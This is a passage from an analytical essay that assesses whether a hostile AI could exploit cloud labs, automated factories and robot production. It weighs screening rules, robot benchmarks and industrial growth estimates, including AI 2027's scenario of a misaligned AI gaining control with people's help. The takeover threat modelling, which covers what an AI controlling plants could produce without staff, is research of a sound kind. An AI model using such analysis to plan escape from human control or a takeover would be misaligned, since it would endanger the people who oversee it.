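Most published concern is about people using cloud labs to develop biological or chemical weapons. The US Department of Homeland Security warned in 2024 that cloud labs could allow people to develop weapons components in secret, though it still considered laboratory access a hurdle (Defense One, *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*, 2024). Brockmann and colleagues worry that remote laboratories could reduce the equipment and trained staff a weapons programme needs, and that limited screening might not deter a determined customer. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told NPR that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable goals (*Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*).

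The RAND report by Lee and colleagues documents the existing labs and examines how bad actors might exploit them. Brockmann and colleagues cite a broader RAND study of AI and chemical and biological weapons, published in January 2025, among their sources when explaining why misuse remains difficult. Customers still need laboratory experience to set sensible objectives and to anticipate where an experiment may fail. They also can't watch the experiment in person, which makes mistakes harder to catch early. RAND researchers have separately called for standard biosecurity measures across cloud labs, so that protection doesn't depend on each company's own policy.

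Brockmann and colleagues think a cloud lab would mainly help with development and testing. They also think military-scale production would be highly unlikely to escape notice, and that turning a laboratory result into a weapon would remain a major obstacle.

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* doesn't count cloud labs among today's top biological risks. There are few of them, their staff ask what a customer is trying to achieve, and they are best at running large numbers of similar tests, which most dangerous work wouldn't require. The paper treats contract research firms, where people do the work, as a greater concern, but still favours introducing safeguards before automation improves.

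This case is convincing for 2026, but the conditions it depends on could change quickly. If more labs adopt cheap online ordering, fewer customers will need to talk to staff. The argument from inexperience is also weaker for a hostile AI than for an untrained person. GPT-5 could already interpret results and plan the next round of experiments, though it relied on Ginkgo's staff for much of the practical knowledge. The limits on instruments, materials and quantities apply to any customer, however capable.

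### Screening customers and orders

Screening can cover the customer, the materials and the experiment. The most developed rules concern companies that make DNA to order, because many biological experiments begin with a purchase from one of them. These companies can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and check that the buyer has a legitimate use for it. The essay suggests that cloud labs do the same and also examine the experimental plan. Labs have their own reason to do this, since their technicians work beside the machines and need to know what is in them.

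In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The framework defined cloud labs, but its requirements were about DNA and the machines that make it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would legally require DNA suppliers to screen orders, whoever funds the buyer.

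Britain published voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make such screening compulsory across the EU, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it becomes law. These measures focus on DNA, so they do little about laboratory orders that don't involve it, such as most work on materials.

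Export controls can apply to information as well as goods. Brockmann and colleagues explain that under EU rules, a cloud lab may need a licence to send a foreign customer certain materials or technical data, and the customer may need one to send samples to the lab. Officials can also require a licence for unlisted items if they suspect a link to a weapons programme. But many young biotechnology companies know little about these duties, and it isn't clear how the rules apply to the services some of them offer. Brockmann and colleagues therefore want governments to contact cloud labs directly and provide guidance written for them.

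## How much factory work machines can do without people

Automated laboratories still need technicians to load plates and clear jams, but some manufacturers say they run parts of their factories with nobody on the production floor, sometimes with the lights off. An AI that took control of such a plant would have few line workers to deceive until equipment broke or materials ran out. How much this would help the AI depends on how many plants can run this way and for how long.

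### Factories that run in the dark

The Japanese robot maker FANUC owns the best-known example of a factory that runs with little human supervision. *Business 2.0*, an American magazine, reported in 2003 that robots at the company were building about 50 robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, says its phone factory in Beijing runs around the clock and can make ten million phones a year. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, an essay from an American think tank, says both companies' plants work with minimal human supervision, but that the robots repeat nearly identical motions and people have to reprogram them whenever the process changes.

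Most of what outsiders know about these plants comes from the companies. A claim of 30 unsupervised days also leaves out how many people stocked the plant beforehand and repaired it afterwards. In 2012 John Markoff of the *New York Times* visited a comparable factory in the Dutch countryside, where Philips makes electric shavers. Its 128 robot arms worked three shifts a day, every day of the year, but the plant still needed several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China that assembled shavers by hand.

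Such factories are unusual. The International Federation of Robotics counted 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2023. South Korea had the most, with 1,012, or about one for every ten workers. These figures understate automation, because a paper mill or a refinery can be highly automated with hardly any robots.

People still do the factory work that varies. According to Policy Gradients, even in the most automated industries they manage the factory floor and do much of the coordination between machines. People also do nearly all sewing and most of the assembly of car wiring. An ordinary factory robot repeats a fixed motion, so every part has to reach it in the same place and facing the same way. Arranging this usually costs more than the robot.

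### AI in the control room

Most industrial controllers follow fixed rules and involve no AI, but AI has started to handle a few processes where such rules work badly. In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI control a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, for 35 days without a break. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because conventional control couldn't manage the process. The plant adopted the system permanently a year later. The AI ran only the column, though, and the rest of the plant had its usual staff.

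AI also writes code for industrial controllers. Siemens sells an assistant that drafts it. In 2024, Mohamad Fakih and colleagues reported raising a language model's success rate at writing this code from 47% to 72% by giving it the errors that automatic checkers found. That model is long out of date, and current ones almost certainly do better.

An AI that can rewrite robots' programs overnight could remove one of the main limits on lights-out (unstaffed) plants, which is that a change of product has to wait for a programmer. The change may still have to wait for new grippers, and a program that matches the plant's drawings can fail because somebody moved a sensor without updating them.

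### Counting the tasks

A task analysis published online in 2026 estimates how much human labour AI could replace in an economy devoted to expanding its own industry. It assumes an AI that can do essentially any job a person can do remotely, and examines the work that would be left.

The analysis starts from the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It replaces human labour with the chips and robots that would do the same work, then calculates which industries this economy would need. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear, so robots would not need to do jobs such as waiting at tables. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers make up much of what remains.

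The author then breaks the occupations in those industries down into activities, using O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. The author weights each activity by how many people perform it, and finally sorts the activities by what it would take to automate them. The table's three manual shares come from applying the author's split of manual work (half in factories, 32% in the field and 18% in maintenance and repair) to the 33% of tasks that are manual.

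| Type of task | Rough share of all tasks | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | 53% | Nothing, or AI on a computer |
| Operating machines such as cranes and lorries | 6% | Sensors and computer control |
| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% | Cameras and gauges |
| Manual work in factories | 16% | Robot arms, grippers, mobile robots |
| Manual work in the field | 11% | Rugged mobile machines |
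| Manual maintenance and repair | 6% | Robots that can reach and handle almost anything |

Factory work looks like the easiest manual work to automate, because engineers can design the building and the flow of parts to suit machines. Outdoor work is harder because the ground and the weather vary. Repair is a small share of the manual work but probably the hardest to automate, because breakdowns differ and the broken part is often in a cramped space behind other equipment.

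These percentages are less reliable than they look. Sorting the activities takes judgement, especially for a job like inspection, where a camera might be able to examine a part but not turn it over. Counting people instead of hours may give an activity that takes ten minutes a week the same weight as one that fills the day. The tables also describe American industry, while many of the world's chips and robot parts are made in East Asia. The author admits to not grading construction tasks one by one and relies on a general impression that the work is coarse and heavy enough for machines.

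The share of tasks that machines can do also differs from the share of output they could produce alone. If machines do 95% of the tasks in a factory and the remaining workers walk out, the factory may produce nothing. The author guesses that a few percent of tasks could not be automated today. This matters little when people are willing to help, because if machines did 97% of the work, the same number of workers could in principle support an economy about 33 times as large. But if an AI had to manage without people, the missing 3% could stop production entirely.

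### Whether robots need hands like ours

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in September 2025 that today's humanoid robots will not learn to be dexterous. Their makers train them largely on video and recorded movements, while human dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks pointed to an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long as usual to pick up and light a match. He argued that AI developers have vast amounts of text and video for training but no similar collection of touch data.

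According to the task analysis, most industrial work doesn't require such a hand. People with numb fingertips become clumsy, but they can still hold a full glass without spilling it. Some amputees farm and weld with a prosthesis made of two metal hooks. Engineers can also mount a screwdriver on the end of a machine's arm, so the machine doesn't need to grip it. Where a task is still too hard, they can often change the product, for example by adding pins that guide two parts into position.

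A well-known failure at Tesla gives some support to both sides. In 2018 Elon Musk described a robot that was supposed to place a fluffy fibreglass mat on each car's battery pack. It kept failing to pick up the mats, a task that is easy for human hands. Tesla then found that the mats were unnecessary and removed them.

Demonstrations over the past year count against Brooks's argument. In 2025 another roboticist, Benjie Holson, published a list of household tasks that seemed beyond the robots of the time. The start-up Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits to having "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. The company's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter without a sense of force, which had seemed certain to be necessary. They learned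 from people who had steered them through each task hundreds of times. However, a demonstration doesn't have to work every time, and Holson has since published a harder list that was still unbeaten when the task analysis appeared.

Robots with fingers remain unreliable, and Tesla's engineers still count the hand among the hardest parts of the Optimus humanoid. In Google DeepMind's July 2026 results, a humanoid with multi-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and managed to use a dustpan in 32%. A pair of robot arms with simple grippers scored 74.2% on general picking and placing, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Picking and placing is easier than tying a bag, so these scores don't directly compare grippers with fingers, but they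 do suggest that a factory would do better to give its robots simple jobs than to wait for good hands.

Some work is hard to do with either approach. Machines can cut and strip wires, but none assembles a complete set of car wiring, because cables bend unpredictably and nearly every set is different. Fitting a connector behind a panel means working by touch alone. Skilled machinists also find faults by touch. A fingertip can feel a step of about a thousandth of an inch, which an ordinary video wouldn't show.

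The argument for redesign is strong for a new factory but much weaker for a hostile AI that controls an existing one, where the cabinets, fasteners and cables are all made for human hands. Changing them would be a form of retooling, with the usual delays, and people would have to do most of the work.

### What robots could do in November 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type that turns camera images and instructions into movements. 宋子乔's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes its trial at Mercedes-Benz car plants in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the assembly line needed them. One Google model kept track of the overall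 task while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

The robot did a real factory job on a real production line, but a 96% success rate means one failure in every 25 attempts. If it moved one bracket a minute, it would fail about every 25 minutes, and someone would have to fix the mistake unless the robot could. The companies call the trial a proof of concept. As 宋子乔 notes, they haven't disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. Without those figures, it is impossible to say how much human labour the robot saved.

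The other main test that month involved general-purpose language models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated Unitree G1, the small Chinese humanoid that security researchers have taken apart. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

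OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded most often, in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought to it, which is the closest of the ten tasks to assembly work. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine. The score therefore depends heavily on which tasks the testers chose. Simulators also imitate contact between objects imperfectly, so a robot that can fit a part in a simulation may jam it in a workshop.

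Real robots did worse on harder tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which compares results across many benchmarks, reports that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with physical robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model fees. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $15 for the same half hour and would probably finish sooner.

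But progress has been very fast. Playground measures a model's odds of outscoring π0, the leading robot model of late 2024. The best model's odds doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. If the five-week pace continued for a year, the best model would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. The time and cost would fall only because the model would waste fewer attempts. At the five-month pace, it would complete about a quarter of the hardest tasks.

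Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart. Specialised robot models are still improving at the slower rate. Even so, the results of November 2026 may not hold for long. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their general models specifically to control robots, because the newest ones do this much better than their coding ability would predict.

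Some failures seem to come from missing knowledge rather than poor control. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October test in simulation where a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Better models might not need such hints. The same test found weaknesses that could matter more in a factory. All four general models did worse when the testers added noise to the camera images or covered part of the lens, and a specialised robot model beat all of them on jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

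Results also depend on how an AI connects to the robot. Anthropic found that models from before this autumn mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but did much better when they supervised a controller that could already make the robot walk or grasp. An AI that seized a robot would benefit from any such controller the robot's makers had installed.

None of these tests measures a whole working day. A factory robot has to do its job thousands of times, keep pace with the machines on either side, and cope when a box of brackets contains the wrong size. Its joints wear out and its grippers get oily, so somebody has to service it. Many of the people in automated factories now spend their time on these problems, but publicly reported trials provide little information about them.

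### Machines that make one thing quickly

Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, thinks humanoid robots attract too much attention. In *Toward deep automation*, he points out that mass production already relies on simple machines that each make one movement. If a product takes 1,000 movements to make, a chain of 1,000 simple devices can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

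The figures are only an illustration, but a bottling line does fill bottles far more cheaply than a room full of humanoid robots could. Such lines are expensive because they require designing hundreds of special devices and making their parts. Drexler expects AI to take over the design work, and computer-controlled cutting machines and 3D printers to make the parts. In this view, designing and building production machinery is the most important work to automate.

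There is already some evidence for the design part. Drexler cites a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot. The robot's arm would have pushed the price to about $40,000, but the company told the BBC that using AI in its engineering had brought the cost down to $1,000.

If a production line has 1,000 devices, each out of order 0.1% of the time, and any one of them can stop the line, the line runs for little more than a third of the time. Factories deal with this by keeping small stocks between stations and employing people to fix things quickly. A more automated line therefore often needs better maintenance than a simple one.

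Drexler concedes that assembling one-of-a-kind machinery is among the hardest jobs to automate, but considers this unimportant because it happens rarely. That is reasonable for a company, which can hire fitters for a few weeks. It matters more for an AI that can't count on human help, because a production line can't make anything until its machinery has been assembled. Drexler's approach would therefore do much more to increase a hostile AI's eventual output than to shorten the wait for the first unit.

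Small manufacturers also prefer specialised machines, for more practical reasons. Chris Albert manages a Florida company that makes boat anchors with four machinists and three warehouse workers, and that tries not to waste time or money. He told CUNY's journalism school, "I don't see robots walking around here." Kyle Crum, who runs a precision manufacturer in Wisconsin, complained that technology firms often offer solutions to problems manufacturers don't have. Many small firms also can't afford the upfront cost.

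They are more interested in AI that improves ordinary industrial robots. One start-up sells software that lets standard robots take instructions in plain English. Another, which has partnered with America's largest military shipbuilder, makes welding machines that can see each part and adjust to it. A shipbuilder representative said this would help with "10,000 things done just once", which ordinary robots do badly.

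These managers are asking whether automation would be profitable, and a hostile AI might not care. Their doubts still affect what it could take over, because it can't hijack robots they never bought. Small firms also supply many of the parts that larger ones assemble, so even a highly automated car plant may depend on a workshop with seven employees and no robots.

### If only the software changed

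If an AI took control of a factory's computers and the staff left, how long production lasted would depend mainly on how the plant moves its materials. A chemical plant, where pumps and pipes do the carrying, could perhaps run for days or weeks before a filter clogged, a pump failed or a tank emptied. A machine shop set up for unattended shifts might last a night or a weekend, until it ran out of metal blanks or broke a cutter. Robots in a car body shop could weld until the panels ran out, but final assembly would stop at once because people do most of the fitting there. A clothing factory would make nothing. These are rough guesses, since nobody has published such an experiment.

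Better software could extend the time machines run without people. An AI might notice a worn bearing early and run that machine more gently, or send work around a failed machine, but it couldn't refill a hopper or replace the bearing.

If the staff stayed, the same AI could achieve much more. It could write new robot programs in hours, find the causes of faults and plan the flow of parts so that machines sat idle less. Robot arms that already had cameras could handle parts that arrived at odd angles. In the task analysis, about half of all the work needs only software or needn't happen at all. Another 14% is operating machines and checking things, which often requires new sensors or controls as well. The remaining third is manual work, which needs robots that most factories don't have. Changing only the software could therefore make an ordinary plant more productive, but the plant would still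 need its workers.

General-purpose robots would change this, because new software can give the same robot new skills. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot connected to the internet. For now, slow thinking and network delays leave long gaps between an agent's commands. The essay adds that this kind of control may be less reliable than established robotic systems. In the Mercedes trial, according to Apptronik's chief executive, a few weeks of extra training greatly improved the model's performance, and performance dropped little when the robot moved to the real production line. A factory that already had hundreds of such robots could gain new abilities in weeks without buying new machines, though only for jobs within the robots' reach and strength.

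## How fast robot production and heavy industry could grow

New software can reach existing robots in weeks, but the world has few robots suited to general work. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, when carmakers made tens of millions of cars. An AI that wanted millions of robots would need somebody to build them, along with the factories, mines and power stations required to make them.

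Published estimates of how fast robot production and heavy industry could grow differ widely, mainly because they count different things and start from different assumptions about what is already in place. In one, output reaches a billion robots a year within five years. In another, 5 to 10 million a year is plausible three years after demand takes off. Several put the doubling time of a fully automated economy at about a year. Nearly all of them assume that people help, or at least don't interfere.

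### Robot output in 2025

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

These figures come from Denain and Rivière, who warn against reading much into the first row. Doubling production is easier at a few thousand robots a year than at half a million, and most buyers of humanoids want them for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work. If output kept doubling every six months anyway, it would reach about 75 million humanoids a year in 2031. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because customers already use them for inspection and security. Production of robot arms, which do most of the robotic work in factories, has grown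 slowly for decades.

### A billion robots from car factories

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from the weight of metal that carmakers process. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. Todd assumes that converted car factories would be half as efficient at making robots:

90 million × 1,500 kg ÷ 80 kg × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year

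Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years. He expects buyers for that many robots, because mass production could bring the cost of running one below a dollar an hour. But his figure is only meant as an order of magnitude, and it depends on converting car plants. If robots had to be built in new factories, starting at 10,000 a year and doubling annually as Tesla's car production did in many years, output would take 17 years to reach a billion a year. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

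The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responded by pointing to the Second World War, when American combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in a year or two and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that people could go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, and that superintelligent AIs could do it in about one year, with governments waiving the rules.

The wartime comparison supports a much lower figure for people working without AI. Tenfold growth in each of two years, followed by three annual doublings, would raise production from 10,000 robots a year to 8 million. Reaching a billion would require tenfold growth five years in a row, which the wartime aircraft industry did not achieve. No calculation supports the one-year figure for superintelligent AI, which is a guess about how much faster such AIs would be.

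One of Todd's readers objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. A large car plant depends on several layers of suppliers that often fill a region, and a shortage at any of them can stop production. The reader also argued that robots need much finer mechanical work than cars, that each robot would need lengthy calibration, and that getting from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

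Tesla's experience at Fremont supports the point about suppliers, because the company had to create a supply chain for its Optimus humanoid. The point about precision is weaker. The reader compared humanoids to chip-making equipment and surgical robots, and assumed they have 240 separate joint movements, whereas commercial humanoids have a few dozen. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Unitree already sells its small G1 humanoid for around $13,500. That price would be impossible if humanoids had to be built like surgical robots. Twenty years therefore looks too long, but weight is still a poor measure of how hard something is to make, because a kilogram of robot hand contains far more small moving parts than a kilogram of car door.

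### How much wars have sped up production

Denain and Rivière looked for historical cases in which a sudden need forced manufacturers to expand. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year, before and after the shock. The last column gives the doubling time at the post-shock rate.

| Case | Before | After | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
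| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted attack (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the cases judged most comparable, the annual growth factor rose to 1.4 to 2.2 times its previous level. Output of four-legged robots now multiplies by about 2.3 a year. With the same increase after a shock, it would multiply by 3.2 to 5 a year, doubling every five to eight months. Output of mature products such as robotic arms and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

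The drone row's growth rate of 32% a year looks too low for attack drones alone. Denain and Rivière also report that attack drone production began in small workshops and has passed two million a year, which implies much faster growth. The 32% figure is close to the growth rate of drone production as a whole, so the row may describe the wider market.

The wartime rates are an imperfect guide for other reasons too. In 1940, American industry had idle plants and millions of unemployed workers, governments could order companies to change what they made, and engineers already understood the products. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its makers than tanks were, so companies would spend more to produce it. Even so, the fastest case in the table grew less than fivefold a year.

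### Gears, factories and workers

Denain and Rivière also counted parts and found that the scarcest are precision reducers, sets of gears that sit between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

The humanoid in this calculation needs six planetary reducers, for joints that bear heavy loads such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Reaching that limit would require every reducer produced, leaving none for other machinery.

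Other parts would run short later. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution position sensors would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids, and there are enough servo motors for 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that building robots would hardly affect the market.

The supply of reducers will grow. They must be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre, but unlike chips they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière treat a fourfold increase by 2030 as a minimum, and think a surge in demand could multiply supply by 10 to 30. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each, though many warehouse jobs don't require such hands.

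Assembling 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, some 40,000 construction workers to build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. These numbers are small for the world economy. The delay would come from building the plants and expanding the suppliers at the same time.

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of fast growth. By the end of 2030, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Drone production could grow sooner because it needs less specialised factories, and 300 to 500 million drones a year is ambitious but physically plausible.

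A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, which is 2,000 times the present supply and far beyond the 30-fold increase. At about 2 kWh per robot, they would also use the world's entire current battery output. Different designs could reduce these needs, so they don't rule out Todd's total, but converting the car plants would be only a small part of the work. The two estimates also have different end dates, but two more years of growth at the fastest wartime rate would raise production from 10 million robots a year to about 216 million, well short of a billion.

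Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that robots would help build more robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. Their figures are therefore a better guide to the first three years than to later ones.

### The robot build-up in AI 2027

The widely read scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes superintelligent AI and robots that build factories. In it, a misaligned AI gains control with people's help. By mid-2028 the AI advises the US government and runs much of the economy. America and China, each afraid of the other, set up special economic zones where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there. The AI directs them through phones and smart glasses.

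At the end of 2028, the zones in *AI 2027* are making a million robots a month. At that rate, robots built to the design Denain and Rivière used would need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times the current supply. Denain and Rivière consider an increase of that size plausible over the three years after a demand shock, but in the scenario it takes months. The scenario's faster growth depends on how good the AI's designs and management are, which nobody can yet measure.

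According to the notes to *AI 2027*, industry converts about five times faster than it did in the Second World War. Ford's Willow Run plant took three years to go from bare ground to peak output, which would take about seven months at that speed. The notes describe the fivefold speedup as a reasonable guess that is very uncertain.

They also estimate that a fully autonomous robot economy would take about a year to double, based partly on comparing a factory's weight with that of its products. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 two-ton cars a year, or 1.5 million tons. The plant's own weight can be estimated from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the plant's larger floor area implies a weight of about 590,000 tons. The plant therefore seems to make more than its own weight in cars every five months.

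This comparison leaves out the steelworks, mines, power stations and parts factories that supply the plant. The plant also doesn't make the machines needed to build another car plant. The comparison shows that heavy equipment can process a great deal of material in a year, but it is weak evidence of how soon a whole industrial system could copy itself.

The scenario's robot economy starts with an advantage because it can buy from the rest of the world. Under the scenario's estimates, this trade would make it double in less than a year while it is small. Later it would outgrow what people could sell to it and have to supply its own materials. The AI's takeover therefore depends on people's cooperation when the robot economy is most vulnerable.

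The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. The single most likely year for AI that could match people across most work was 2027, but median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a forecast, then described a world where superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not intervened.

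Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates forward again on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts change the estimate of when a robot build-up might begin, but they contain no new evidence on how fast factories could then grow.

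### Forethought's two calculations

Forethought reaches a doubling time of about a year by two routes. Both assume today's machinery and plenty of AI to operate it.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories and machines, the capital stock can double in a year. Forethought's page gives American manufacturing $2.6 billion of output in 2022 from $5.4 billion of physical capital, but both figures should be in trillions. Official statistics put manufacturing at a little over a tenth of a $26 trillion economy, or roughly $2.7 trillion, and the capital figure makes sense only in trillions because the United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets. The doubling time is about two years either way, since the ratio is the same.

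Forethought then adjusts this figure. The time needed to build factories and the cost of labour, which the calculation ignores, would lengthen the doubling time. But automated factories could run day and night, and superhuman management might make them two to four times as productive. Forethought concludes that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

The second route is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could earn the cost of making another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought supposes that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

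Forethought explains that the five-month estimate is too short because a robot's price includes only a little of the cost of the factory that made it. A factory normally spreads its cost over perhaps ten years of products, but if the number of robots and factories had to double every year, each year's output would have to cover the cost of a whole new factory. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them at the usual speed. Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

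The second route also values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. This may be why Forethought gives that route less weight. The first route avoids this problem but treats all factory output, including food and medicines, as though it could become machinery. Both routes give an estimate of a year only after several rough adjustments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Forethought's closing summary more cautiously puts the first doublings at "a few years, rather than months or decades". By comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

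The pace might then increase. In many industries, costs fall as total production grows, and Forethought expects robot numbers to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. A reader objected that energy sets a limit on this if the factories run on solar power. A panel has to work for something like a year to generate as much energy as its makers used, so a solar-powered economy could hardly double in weeks without much better panels. (Forethought's fastest speeds belong to a later stage that relies on nanotechnology.)

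### A model of an economy that builds itself

The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which follows materials and machines through the entire economy. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also starts from the US input-output tables, using a version that covers 398 industries. He adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced.

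The calculation assumes that machines can do every job but that production methods otherwise stay the same. In the table, the growth rate falls as Binder adds more realistic conditions. The rates compound continuously, so 0.6 a year means doubling in a little over a year.

| Conditions, each added to those above | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (1.1 years to double) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
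| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels cost more | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 year) |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots takes only 1.4% of output, while machinery rises from 1.1% to 17% and construction from about 5% to nearly 20%. Even if a $30,000 robot and the computing both cost ten times as much, an economy running its plants as it does now would still double in about two years. Binder explains that today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, most investment replaces worn-out equipment, and extra factories would have nobody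 to staff them.

Energy is a more serious constraint. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil. An economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year, even with plants running day and night. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* replied that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, which would slow growth further. However, the commenter also said that companies can turn coal or natural gas into oil. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that production without people would need less capital, since a mine with no staff needs no offices, driver's cabs or payroll department.

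The growth rates in the table apply to an economy already arranged for growth. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks how long it would take to get there, beginning with a simple model. K is the capital of a fully automated sector that reinvests all its output and grows at rate g. The existing economy produces Y a year and invests a share s of it in the new sector:

dK/dt = gK + sY

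If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Each unit of annual output requires v units of capital, so the new sector matches the old economy when K = vY. Total output has then doubled, and the time this takes is:

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

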